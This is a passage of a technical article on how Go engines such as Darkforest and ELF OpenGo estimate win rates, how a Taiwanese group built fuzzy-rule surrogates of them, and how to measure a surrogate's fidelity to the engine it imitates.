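# Approximating Go engines with fuzzy rules: how much of the engine's judgement survives

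## How Go engines estimate win rates, and how fuzzy rules work

A Go engine is a program that plays the board game Go. The strong engines of the past decade combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Besides choosing moves, they output a short list of suggested moves, a count of the search effort spent on each, and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. Between 2017 and 2019, a group led from the National University of Tainan in Taiwan used these outputs from two Facebook engines, Darkforest and ELF OpenGo, to build systems of if-then rules. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a condition such as "Black's win rate is high" can hold to a degree. Some of the systems identify the winner of a game, while others aim to reproduce ELF OpenGo's estimate of the chance of winning.

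Fuzzy rules are attractive because a person can read them, unlike the millions of weights in a neural network. If a short list of rules came close to the engine's estimated win rate, it might help to explain that estimate or to teach Go players. How close the rules can come depends on what the engine's estimates represent and on how fuzzy rules transform their inputs.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, starting with Black. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Under the Chinese rules, players score one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, called komi, for moving second. Komi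 is usually 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan (written 1d to 7d). Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9.

Go was hard for computers for a long time. A player has up to 362 moves to choose from each turn (361 points or a pass), a game lasts hundreds of moves, and one extra stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but there is no similar count for Go.

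### From a position to a win rate

Engines get around this with two kinds of network output. A policy network takes the board as input and assigns a probability to every legal move, so the search can concentrate on a few. A value network takes the same input and estimates who will win as a single number. Some engines have only the policy network, and some have one network with both outputs.

The engine looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. It builds the tree by running thousands of simulations, which Go papers often call rollouts. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree, favouring those that have done well so far and those rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, evaluates it, and then updates the average result at every position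 along its path.

*Type-2 Fuzzy Ontology and Fuzzy Markup Language for Real-World Applications*, a conference tutorial by Lee, Acampora and Tian (2016), uses a small tree to show how simulations update a win rate. The root is labelled 22/40 because Black has won 22 of the 40 simulations so far. Its two branches are labelled 2/10 and 20/30. It is Black's turn, so the next simulation takes the 20/30 branch. White then chooses between 10/18 and 10/12, and the simulation takes 10/18, where Black has done worse. Black's next choice is between 9/10 and 1/8, and the simulation takes 9/10. There the search adds a new position, which results in a Black win, and every label along the path gains one win and one game. The root is now 23/41, which raises Black's win rate from 0.55 to 0.56.

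All the numbers in the Tainan systems come from this procedure. The simulation number of a move is how many simulations passed through it. The suggested moves are the candidates at the root that the search favours, and the win rate is the average result stored in the tree. Because the search keeps returning to moves that do well, a high simulation number is also a sign of a good move, so the simulation number and win rate are not independent evidence.

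A win rate after search can differ considerably from the network's first output. AutoGo, an online Go program with a teaching mode, displays the two separately, next to the policy network's probabilities, so learners can see which moves look better or worse after the search has examined them. When a paper reports "the engine's win rate", it matters which of the two it is, and it matters even more how the engine evaluates new positions during a simulation. Darkforest and ELF OpenGo do this differently.

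### Darkforest: counting simulated games

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Darkforest, which combines a 12-layer policy network with search. Tian and Zhu trained the network on records of human games to predict the next moves, up to three moves ahead in the stronger versions. Darkforest has no value network.

During its search, Darkforest sorts the legal moves by the network's probabilities and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to 0.8 or the list reaches its maximum length, which was three to five moves in the version that played in public. It chooses among these moves using only their win rates and visit counts. When a simulation adds a new position, a fast set of hand-made rules called the default policy plays the game out for both sides. The policy looks for small local patterns, saves its own side's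 stones from capture and attacks stones that are about to be captured. The search records each of these simulated games, called playouts, as a win or a loss. Darkforest's win rate is the number of playouts won divided by the number played.

A count of this kind has errors from chance and from the crude play in the playouts. If the playouts were independent, the standard error of a win rate near one half would be about 0.016 with 1,000 playouts and 0.05 with 100. More simulations shrink the chance error but do much less to reduce the error from crude play. If the default policy tends to lose a fight that a competent player would win, every playout that contains the fight is biased in the same direction. The short list of candidate moves can also cause errors. Tian and Zhu report that it sometimes leaves out the one local move that saves or kills a group. When it does, the search does not count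 any game in which a player finds that move.

In his part of the tutorial, Tian says that a value network was added to Darkforest in July 2016 and lists it among the contents of the open release, which the Tainan group ran. However, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go*, describe their copy as Tian and Zhu's paper does, with playouts and without a value network. The group's Darkforest win rates therefore probably came from playouts, though the release may have mixed in some of the value network's output.

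### ELF OpenGo: averaging a network's forecasts

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reimplements AlphaZero, the self-taught engine from Google's DeepMind laboratory. One network produces both the move probabilities and the value. It learned without human games, from about 20 million games that the engine played against itself on 2,000 graphics processors.

The search follows AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search that chooses the move with the largest Q + U at each step inside the tree. Q is the average result of the move so far, and U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is its number of visits. The bonus starts high for moves with a high P and shrinks as visits accumulate. Darkforest uses its network only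 to decide which moves enter the list, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses its network's probabilities throughout the search.

ELF OpenGo's network evaluates each new position once instead of using a playout, and Q is the mean of these evaluations over all the positions the search has examined below the move. Suppose three simulations pass through a move. In Darkforest, they might record two wins and a loss, which gives a win rate of 0.67. In ELF OpenGo, they might produce forecasts of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, which average to 0.55.

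What the forecasts mean follows from the training. For every position in the self-play games, training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

in which v is the network's value and z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The middle term pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the shares of visits that the search gave to each move, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. Only the squared error concerns the win rate. On average it is smallest when v equals the mean result in positions of that kind. If the player to move wins with probability q, that mean is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the win rate is q = (v + 1)/2, and a value of −0.2 corresponds to a win rate of 0.4.

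The value q is based on games the engine played against itself. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, which made Black resign too soon. Tian and colleagues corrected for this by training on equal numbers of Black wins and White wins. The value therefore reflects a pool of games in which Black and White win equally often, regardless of how komi affects the balance in real play.

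### Why the two win rates are different quantities

Darkforest and ELF OpenGo both give a win rate from 0 to 1. Darkforest's is the share of games a player wins when a search chooses the first moves and simple rules play the rest. ELF OpenGo's is a forecast of the result when a very strong engine plays both sides to the end. The two would differ even if both estimates had no error, just as beginners and masters have different odds of winning from the same winning position.

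Playouts and value networks also make different errors. Tian guesses in the tutorial that playouts are good at complicated local battles and value networks at evaluating the whole board. He also calls playout evaluation noisy and slow.

A later Tainan paper, *A GFML-based Robot Agent for Human and Machine Cooperative Learning* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2019), lists win rates from Darkforest and ELF OpenGo for games that AlphaGo Master, a DeepMind engine, played online against professionals. The two engines' estimates can differ widely. After fifteen moves by each side in one game, Darkforest gives Black a win rate of 0.493, about even, while ELF OpenGo gives 0.294. In a row near the end of the training data, Darkforest gives Black 0.879 and ELF OpenGo gives 0.995. Darkforest's estimate is closer to 0.5 in both rows, as one would expect from weak playouts, which let the losing side recover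 more often than strong play does. Two rows don't show whether this holds for the rest of the data.

Neither number directly estimates the result of a game between two human players. Silver and colleagues trained one network on human games and another by self-play. The self-play network was a far stronger player, but the network trained on human games better predicted who won games between human professionals. A win rate can therefore be very useful for choosing moves even if it is mediocre at predicting human results.

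*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also compares networks with playouts, using newer engines. It takes estimates of territory from KataGo's network and checks them against averages over 200 playouts by another engine, Leela Zero. Leela Zero uses 20 search visits for every move in these playouts, so the games are far better than Darkforest's default policy could produce, but they also take far more computation. The weakness of Darkforest's estimate comes more from the default policy's poor play than from the use of playouts.

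### How strong the engines were

Darkforest's network, without any search, held a rank of 3d on the KGS Go server. With 75,000 simulations a move it reached 5d, and a version with 110,000 took third place in the server's January 2016 tournament. The competition version used more computing power and perhaps better-tuned parameters than the open release, according to the release's README, which is reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DarkForest, the Facebook Go engine*. According to Tian's slides, a version on four graphics processors reached 6d to 7d in tests by the Tainan group's leader, Chang-Shing Lee, and his team.

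ELF OpenGo was much stronger. An early model from April 2018 played 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30 and won them all, using under 50 seconds a move while its opponents had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open engine, by 980 games to 18. The final model was stronger still. During the games against professionals, the engine's estimated win rate sometimes dropped suddenly, partly because it misread ladders, which are long forced chases across the board. Its judgement also depended on the number of simulations. Doubling that number still made the final model considerably stronger, so an ELF OpenGo win rate is hard to interpret without it.

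KataGo is now the leading open engine. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it already beat ELF OpenGo in 246 of 400 games at about nine seconds a move, and volunteers were still training it in September 2026. The Tainan group used engines that were good for their time. The target for the group's later rules was ELF OpenGo's win rate, which is a superhuman engine's estimate but not a definitive evaluation of a position.

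### Fuzzy sets and Mamdani rules

A fuzzy set such as "high" assigns a win rate of 0.66 a degree of membership between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary logic treats it as either high or not high. The membership function gives this degree for every possible value. The Tainan systems mostly use trapezoidal functions, each defined by four numbers [a, b, c, d]. Membership is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c, and falls in a straight line to 0 at d. At a value x, it equals (x − a)/(b − a) on the rising side and (d − x)/(d − c) on the falling side.

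Lee and colleagues' 2019 paper starts with three sets for Darkforest's win rate. Low applies fully up to 0.3 and fades out by 0.4. Medium is the trapezoid [0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7], and High begins at 0.6 and applies fully from 0.7 upwards. A win rate of 0.66 lies where Medium and High overlap, so it is High to the degree (0.66 − 0.6)/0.1 = 0.6 and Medium to the degree (0.7 − 0.66)/0.1 = 0.4. These degrees measure how well each word fits a number whose value is certain, so they are not probabilities.

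Mamdani inference, which takes its name from the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, turns such degrees into an output. Take two rules made up for the purpose, with the paper's own trapezoids:

- Rule A: if Darkforest's win rate is High and its simulation number is High, then ELF OpenGo's win rate is High.
- Rule B: if Darkforest's win rate is Medium and its simulation number is High, then ELF OpenGo's win rate is Medium High.

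The paper rescales simulation numbers to the range from 0 to 1 and defines High for them as [0.4, 0.6, 1, 1]. In an example with a win rate of 0.66 and a simulation number of 0.5, the simulation number is High to the degree 0.5.

The next step combines the conditions within each rule. Rules with "and" usually take the minimum, so a rule holds only to the degree that its weakest condition does. Rule A holds to the degree min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5, and Rule B to the degree min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4. Rules with "or" use the maximum instead. The tutorial's stock example is a restaurant rule that if the food is rancid or the service is poor, the tip is cheap.

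Each rule then contributes its output set, cut off at the degree to which the rule holds. The output sets in the paper are the trapezoids [0.7, 0.8, 1, 1] for High and [0.4, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8] for Medium High. Rule A cuts High off at 0.5, and Rule B cuts Medium High off at 0.4. Taking the maximum of the two cut-off sets at each point gives a single shape. It rises from 0 to 0.4 between 0.40 and 0.46, stays level until 0.74, rises to 0.5 at 0.75, and stays there until 1.

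The last step, called defuzzification, reduces the shape to a single number. The usual method takes the shape's centre of gravity, the point on the horizontal axis where a cardboard cutout of it would balance. Dividing the area weighted by position (0.1852) by the area (0.2535) gives 0.73. The two rules therefore turn a Darkforest win rate of 0.66 into an estimate of 0.73 for ELF OpenGo.

Centre-of-gravity defuzzification limits how extreme the system's output can be. With the paper's untuned High set, the largest possible output is the centre of gravity of the full High trapezoid, about 0.87, and by symmetry the smallest is about 0.13. ELF OpenGo's win rate in the paper's data reaches 0.995. A fuzzy system of this kind can follow the engine to such extreme values only if tuning moves the trapezoids, and even then outputs close to 0 or 1 are hard to reach.

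Flat tops cause a different loss. Every value between 0.4 and 0.6 is fully Medium, so the rules treat a Darkforest win rate of 0.41 the same as one of 0.59. The inputs in the third and fifteenth rows of the paper's training data differ slightly, but each input sits on the flat part of the same set in both rows. The untuned rules must therefore give both rows the same output, even though ELF OpenGo's win rate for Black is 0.457 in one and 0.294 in the other.

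A full rule base needs a rule for every combination of sets, so the number of rules grows quickly as inputs are added. The 2019 paper uses four inputs with two sets each and two inputs with three sets each, so a full rule base would have 2⁴ × 3² = 144 rules. A person can read each rule, but perhaps not keep all 144 in mind at once.

### Writing the rules down

The Tainan group writes its systems in Fuzzy Markup Language (FML), an XML format that became the standard IEEE 1855-2016. An FML file has a knowledge base, which lists the variables and their fuzzy sets, and a rule base. In simplified form, the High set for Darkforest's win rate and Rule A look like this:

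```xml
<fuzzyVariable name="DarkforestWinRate" domainLeft="0" domainRight="1" type="input">
  <fuzzyTerm name="High">
    <trapezoidShape param1="0.6" param2="0.7" param3="1" param4="1"/>
  </fuzzyTerm>
</fuzzyVariable>

<rule name="RuleA" connector="and" andMethod="MIN" weight="1.0">
  <antecedent>
    <clause><variable>DarkforestWinRate</variable><term>High</term></clause>
    <clause><variable>SimulationNumber</variable><term>High</term></clause>
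  </antecedent>
  <consequent>
    <then><clause><variable>ElfWinRate</variable><term>High</term></clause></then>
  </consequent>
</rule>
```

The format is designed so that the same file can run on different hardware and people can exchange and compare systems. It is only a notation, so a file looks the same whether an expert chose the four parameters by hand or an algorithm tuned them on thousands of positions.

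### Surrogates, and what they read

A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers fit to another model's outputs, to stand in for that model or to explain it. They judge it by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original's, rather than by how well it predicts who wins the game.

Surrogates of a Go engine come in two kinds, which differ in their input. One kind approximates the engine's estimate from the stones on the board, or from features a player could point to, such as a group's liberties or the size of a territory. If a few clear rules are enough to do this, they relate the engine's judgement to what is on the board.

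The other kind takes another engine's outputs as its inputs. In *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), Darkforest first analyses the game and supplies the fuzzy rules with simulation numbers, win rates and the top-move rate, which is the share of a player's moves so far that were among Darkforest's five suggestions. The 2019 system takes the same three quantities for each player, and its target is ELF OpenGo's win rate. The rules never take the positions of the stones as input. A neural network and thousands of playouts have already done the hard part, which is judging the position, so the rules do something closer to converting between two scales.

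Such a conversion can be useful, since Darkforest's number and ELF OpenGo's are different quantities. But the surrogate's only inputs are six numbers from Darkforest, so it gives the same output for any two positions where those numbers match. The output that minimizes squared error is the average of ELF OpenGo's win rates over all positions that share the six numbers, and the spread of the win rates around that average is error that no tuning of the rules can remove. If ELF OpenGo's value network detects something on the board that doesn't affect Darkforest's search, the rules can't recover it.

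## How to measure whether a surrogate agrees with an engine

Fidelity to the engine's output, accuracy about the result of the game and similarity to the engine's workings each need their own test. Suppose that ELF OpenGo gives Black a win rate of 0.80, a set of fuzzy rules gives 0.78, and Black loses. The rules matched the engine closely but predicted the wrong winner. With an output of 0.30, they would have been right about the winner but a poor approximation of the engine. Neither number would show whether the rules work anything like the engine does.

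### Fidelity and accuracy in rule extraction

The distinction between fidelity and accuracy comes from research on extracting readable rules from neural networks, which began in the late 1980s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle gave the field its standard criteria in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the rules and the network agree. The other two criteria are consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples the same way, and their comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

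Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured accuracy and fidelity side by side. Their algorithm, Trepan, grows a small decision tree that imitates a trained network. When the training data run short, Trepan makes up new examples and uses the network's classifications of them as the answers. Anyone who fits a surrogate to a Go engine can do the same, since the engine will evaluate any legal position. On test examples that played no part in the fitting, the results were:

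| Data set | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The tree for DNA promoters agreed with the true answers more often than with the network it was imitating. When there are only two classes, the share of examples that both the tree and the network get wrong is half of (network's errors + tree's errors − disagreements). On the congressional votes, the network was wrong on 7.8% of examples, and both were wrong on about 6.5%. On the promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4%, and both were wrong on under 4%. Both trees were at most three percentage points less accurate than their networks, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the votes tree was a much better copy.

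Zhou (2004) argued in *Rule Extraction* that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, the rules can't both agree with it and give the right answer, so they lose either accuracy or fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules generalised better than the original network, and making those rules more faithful would have made them worse predictors.

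Zhou's solution was to choose one goal and drop the criterion it doesn't need. Someone who wants an accurate and readable predictor can ignore fidelity, which Zhou calls extracting rules "using" a network. Extracting rules "for" a network means trying to understand it, so accuracy can be ignored, and rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign because they can't show how it behaves. Researchers still mix up the two goals. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) finds that related work on tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) compares methods by predictive performance and neglects fidelity.

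The conflict arises only where the network is wrong, so for a network with 92% accuracy it affects 8% of the examples. It can arise more often in Go, because ELF OpenGo's forecasts assume very strong play on both sides. Even a perfect forecast will also sometimes be wrong about the winner. Black loses 40% of the positions where its true chance of winning is 0.6, so a perfect copy of a perfect engine would be only 60% accurate on those positions.

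### Whether the surrogate works like the engine

Two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* uses the term internal fidelity for agreement in how the models work, and describes it as notably hard to assess. One general method ranks the inputs by their importance to the surrogate and to the original model and compares the rankings, which requires both models to have the same inputs. ELF OpenGo takes the board as input, while the Tainan group's 2019 rules take six numbers from Darkforest, so the two have no common inputs to rank.

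A partial substitute is to change the position, for example by adding a stone that breaks a ladder, and check whether the rules' output changes when ELF OpenGo's does. This still tests only behaviour, but it is harder to pass by coincidence than a comparison on ordinary positions.

A convincing explanation does not guarantee that a surrogate matches the engine. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to the behaviour of simulated agents and had a language model turn the trees' rules into explanations. In one search-and-rescue setting, a human expert judged that all 20 explanations identified the agent's goal correctly. Yet the language model correctly predicted the agent's next action in only 40% of those cases, compared with 65% when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. The trees did improve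 its predictions in the other five settings. A fidelity score also cannot show whether fuzzy rules make good explanations.

### Five measures of fidelity

Let eᵢ be the engine's win rate for Black in position i, sᵢ the surrogate's, and n the number of positions. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − eᵢ)²

Its square root is easier to read, since an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the win rate. R-squared compares the squared errors with the spread of the engine's own win rates around their mean ē:

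R² = 1 − Σ (sᵢ − eᵢ)² / Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

R² is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that always outputs the engine's mean evaluation, ē, and negative for anything worse than that. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) uses R² to measure fidelity and calculates it on both training and test data.

Agreement on who is ahead is the share of positions in which the two win rates fall on the same side of 0.5:

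(1/n) Σ 1[(sᵢ − 0.5)(eᵢ − 0.5) > 0]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of positions that the surrogate and the engine put in the same order:

2/(n(n − 1)) Σ 1[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ) > 0], summed over pairs with i < j

Random ordering gives about 0.5. *RuDi* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used this measure for rules that imitate neural networks which score people's behaviour, for instance to detect vandals on Wikipedia. The rules scored between 0.76 and 0.92 on three data sets. On the Wikipedia data, they had a fidelity of 0.92 and a simple linear model had 0.89, but the two were almost equally good at identifying the real vandals (0.967 and 0.964, where 1 is perfect). Comparing accuracy can therefore miss differences in fidelity, even with thousands of test cases.

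Move match applies to surrogates that choose moves. If aᵢ is the surrogate's move and bᵢ the engine's, it is

(1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = bᵢ]

A surrogate that only outputs win rates can also choose moves, by evaluating the position after each candidate and taking the best. Move match counts every mismatch equally, which is a weakness. If the engine gives its top two moves win rates of 0.61 and 0.60, choosing the second hardly matters, whereas a different mismatch might lose the game. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) reports an example from a map in the video game StarCraft II where the player controls eight marines. One decision tree matched the original network's actions 76.5% of the time and won 0.7% of its games. A support vector machine, which classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples, matched 76.9% and won 78.8%.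 For Go, it would help to report the average win rate lost through mismatches, using the engine's estimates.

The measures can disagree sharply. The following win rates for Black are invented, as are the winners:

| Position | Engine | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | White |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.47 | Black |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | Black |
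| 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 | White |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Black |

| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on who is ahead | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Accuracy about the winner | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Surrogate A nearly matches the engine in the lopsided positions but has the wrong player ahead in every close one. It also picks the eventual winner in all five positions, while the engine does so in only two, which is a small example of Zhou's conflict. Surrogate B gets the order and the leader right every time, but its outputs are too close to 0.5. Fuzzy rules with centre-of-gravity defuzzification tend to have the same problem.

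B's fault is easy to repair: stretching its outputs with a fitted straight line would raise its R² to 0.98. No such line would put A's close positions in the right order. The squared correlation, often also called R², is unaffected by the squeeze and is 0.98 for B even without the repair. A paper that reports R² should therefore give the formula.

### What to compare a score with

An MSE of 0.01 could be excellent or useless, depending on what a trivial method would achieve on the same positions. The simplest baseline is a constant, such as the engine's average win rate in the training games. For rules that take Darkforest's win rate as an input, a more demanding baseline is that win rate itself, copied straight to the output. A single smooth curve from Darkforest's win rate to ELF OpenGo's is harder to beat again. If 144 rules do no better than the curve, the other inputs and the rules have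 added nothing. The improvement over any baseline is

1 − MSE of the surrogate / MSE of the baseline

which is the same idea as R² with a different comparison.

Fidelity scores for classifiers need a baseline too. Craven and Shavlik compare the accuracy of their Trepan trees with that of trees learned directly from the data, but they give fidelity only for their own trees. On the congressional votes, the ordinary tree was wrong in 10.8% of cases and the network in 7.8%, so the two must have agreed at least 81.4% of the time, even if they never made a mistake on the same example. The 95.9% fidelity of Trepan's tree is a real improvement on that minimum, but a smaller one than the score alone suggests, and the ordinary tree may have agreed with the network more often than the minimum.

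The engine's search can give slightly different win rates when it runs twice on the same position, which limits how low a surrogate's error can go. If the win rates vary around their average with variance σ², no surrogate can have an expected MSE below σ² against a single run. The mean squared difference between two independent runs is 2σ², so running the engine twice on each test position and halving that difference gives an estimate of the limit.

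Herbinger and colleagues also check stability by refitting the surrogate on slightly different data and seeing whether it divides the inputs the same way. For fuzzy rules, this would mean tuning them on different games. If two tuned versions have the same MSE but different definitions of a "high" win rate, a Go player should not read much into either one.

### Which positions to test on

Successive positions in a game share nearly all their stones and usually have similar win rates. If a researcher shuffles the positions and sets aside a random tenth for testing, almost every test position has close neighbours in the training data. A surrogate that returned the win rate of the most similar training position would score well and might fail completely on a new game. Holding out whole games avoids this problem because no game then has positions in both the training and test data. Zhang, Xiong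 and colleagues similarly split their data by user rather than by individual action. The number of games also matters more than the number of positions, since 4,000 positions from 20 games are closer to 20 independent pieces of evidence than to 4,000.

The choice of games is harder. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) describes three ways to calculate fidelity for a system that acts. They use situations the original gets into, situations the surrogate gets into, or situations selected for their interest. The results can differ because a small error leads the surrogate into situations the original would have avoided, where it may make larger errors. Bewley cites decision trees that imitated driving programs. The largest trees matched over 99.9% of the programs' actions on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding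 crashes.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues compared several measures on the same surrogates in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The surrogates approximated neural networks that had learned by trial and error how much reward each action brings. In one task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The network reached the top in all 100 test episodes. Dahlin and colleagues fitted decision trees of depths 2 to 9 to 167,085 of the network's choices and measured the share of matching actions on a grid of 10,000 states. They also ran each tree and the network from 400 starting states and calculated the difference in reward collected, which they call value error.

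For ordinary decision trees, the action match rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more earned about as much reward as the network or slightly more. The value error hardly changed, rising slightly. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that action match predicted performance better than value error did. Their value error compares what happens when two controllers act, whereas the MSE above compares two forecasts for the same position, so their finding doesn't mean that move match is a better measure than MSE for Go.

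In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, neither measure clearly predicted performance for some of the trees. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid contained many states that a competent controller would rarely reach. A set of random Go positions would have the same fault to a much greater degree, because hardly any of them would resemble positions from real games.

The last task Dahlin and colleagues tested was a racing game played from images, with 12 possible actions. They recorded the network over 10 episodes on each of three tracks, giving 2,310 to 3,320 images per track. Deep decision trees and the best support vector machines matched nearly all the network's actions on the validation images and drove as well as it did. Support vector machines that matched up to about 60% of its actions could barely drive. Dahlin and colleagues split the images at random and do not say whether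 they kept each episode's images together. The car also started from the same point every time, so many validation images probably had near-copies in the training data. The surrogates did learn to drive these tracks, but the scores don't show how they would do on a new one.

### Close games and unfamiliar positions

Most Go games have long stretches in which one player is clearly winning, and these positions can dominate an average. Suppose that half the test positions have an engine win rate of 0.05 and half have 0.95. A surrogate that can only output 0.15 or 0.85 gets an R² of 0.95 if it always has the right player ahead, even though it can't tell a small lead from a large one. Scoring close positions separately, say those with an engine win rate between 0.4 and 0.6, avoids this problem. In the invented example, surrogate A's R² falls from 0.96 on all five positions to −3.15 on the three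 close ones, while B's rises from 0.43 to 0.83. R² is unstable when engine win rates vary as little as they do within a narrow band, so it should be reported with the MSE and the agreement on who is ahead.

High fidelity on new games of a familiar kind may not extend to other kinds of position. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. They trained two-layer networks to predict the next closing bracket, using 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They simplified the step that determines which earlier brackets the network uses. One method kept only the few directions along which the network's internal vectors varied most in the training data.

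With just four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do. A different simplification made the network look at a single earlier bracket. It matched the original except on sequences nested deeper than those in training, where it did slightly better, so someone who studied only this version would have overestimated the network.

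Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs. For words that had appeared earlier in the program, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. They found no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest when the right prediction depended on one precise detail, and smaller when the surrounding text contained many clues.

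These networks were small, and none played Go. Friedman and colleagues changed only one part of a network at a time, while a fuzzy surrogate replaces the whole engine. A complete replacement is unlikely to generalise more reliably than a partial one. Go also has positions where a single detail decides the outcome, such as a distant stone that breaks a ladder. A surrogate fitted to professional games therefore needs testing on ladders, large fights and games between much weaker players before anyone relies on it in those cases.

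### A checklist for surrogates of Go engines

- Which engine and version did the surrogate imitate, with how many simulations per move, and was the target the network's first estimate or the win rate after search?
- Does the main score compare the surrogate with the engine or with the winner of the game?
- Did the researchers keep whole games out of both fitting and tuning, and how many games did they test on?
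- Does the surrogate beat a constant, its own raw input and a simple curve fitted to that input?
- What are the MSE and the agreement on who is ahead in close positions?
- If it chooses moves, how much win rate do its mismatches cost?
- How much do two runs of the engine differ on the same positions?
- Do the rules stay much the same after tuning on different games?
- How well does the surrogate match the engine on unfamiliar positions, such as ladders or games between weaker players?
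- If the researchers say that it works like the engine, what evidence do they have besides matching outputs?

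## Rules that judge a game from Darkforest's search, 2017

The Tainan group's two systems from 2017 turn Darkforest's numbers into words about who is winning. The assessment agent, which Lee and colleagues describe, gives one of five verdicts after each move: an obvious advantage for Black, a possible advantage for Black, uncertain, a possible advantage for White, or an obvious advantage for White. The prediction agent combines these verdicts from three or four stretches of a game into one for the whole game.

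The group scored both systems on how accurately they predicted the winner, not on how closely they matched Darkforest's win rate. That win rate is one of the inputs, so it could be reproduced without any rules. The rules add something only if they predict the winner better than Darkforest does or put its numbers into words that help a player.

### Six numbers from the search

After each move, the assessment agent finds the player's move among Darkforest's five suggestions and takes that move's simulation number and win rate as inputs. At move 51 of an example game, Darkforest's first suggestion had 12,983 simulations and a win rate of 0.461, while the other four had between 712 and 2,811 simulations. Black played the first suggestion, so Black's inputs were 12,983 and 0.461. After White's reply, White's inputs were 13,877 and 0.535.

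The two win rates add up to almost exactly 1 because each is one player's chance of winning the same game, so the second gives little information beyond the first.

A player can have a high simulation number while losing. A player in a lost position may have only one sensible reply, and the search will then spend nearly all its simulations on it. This happened when Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9-dan professional, played AlphaGo Master. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Chou's highest simulation number of the game (20,152) and his lowest win rate (0.29) both came at move 117. He resigned after Master's next move. The rules nevertheless treat a high simulation number for Black as a sign that Black is winning.

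The last two inputs are the players' top-move rates. After k moves in total, Black has made n = ⌈k/2⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Let x₁ to x₅ be the number of times Black played Darkforest's first to fifth suggestion, and x₆ the number of times Black played something else. As Lee and colleagues calculate it in their worked example, Black's top-move rate is

100 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + w₆x₆) / n

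White's rate uses ⌊k/2⌋, rounded down. By move 51, Black had made 26 moves: 11 first suggestions, 5 second, 6 third, 1 fourth, no fifth and 3 moves that were not on the list. Lee and colleagues try three sets of weights:

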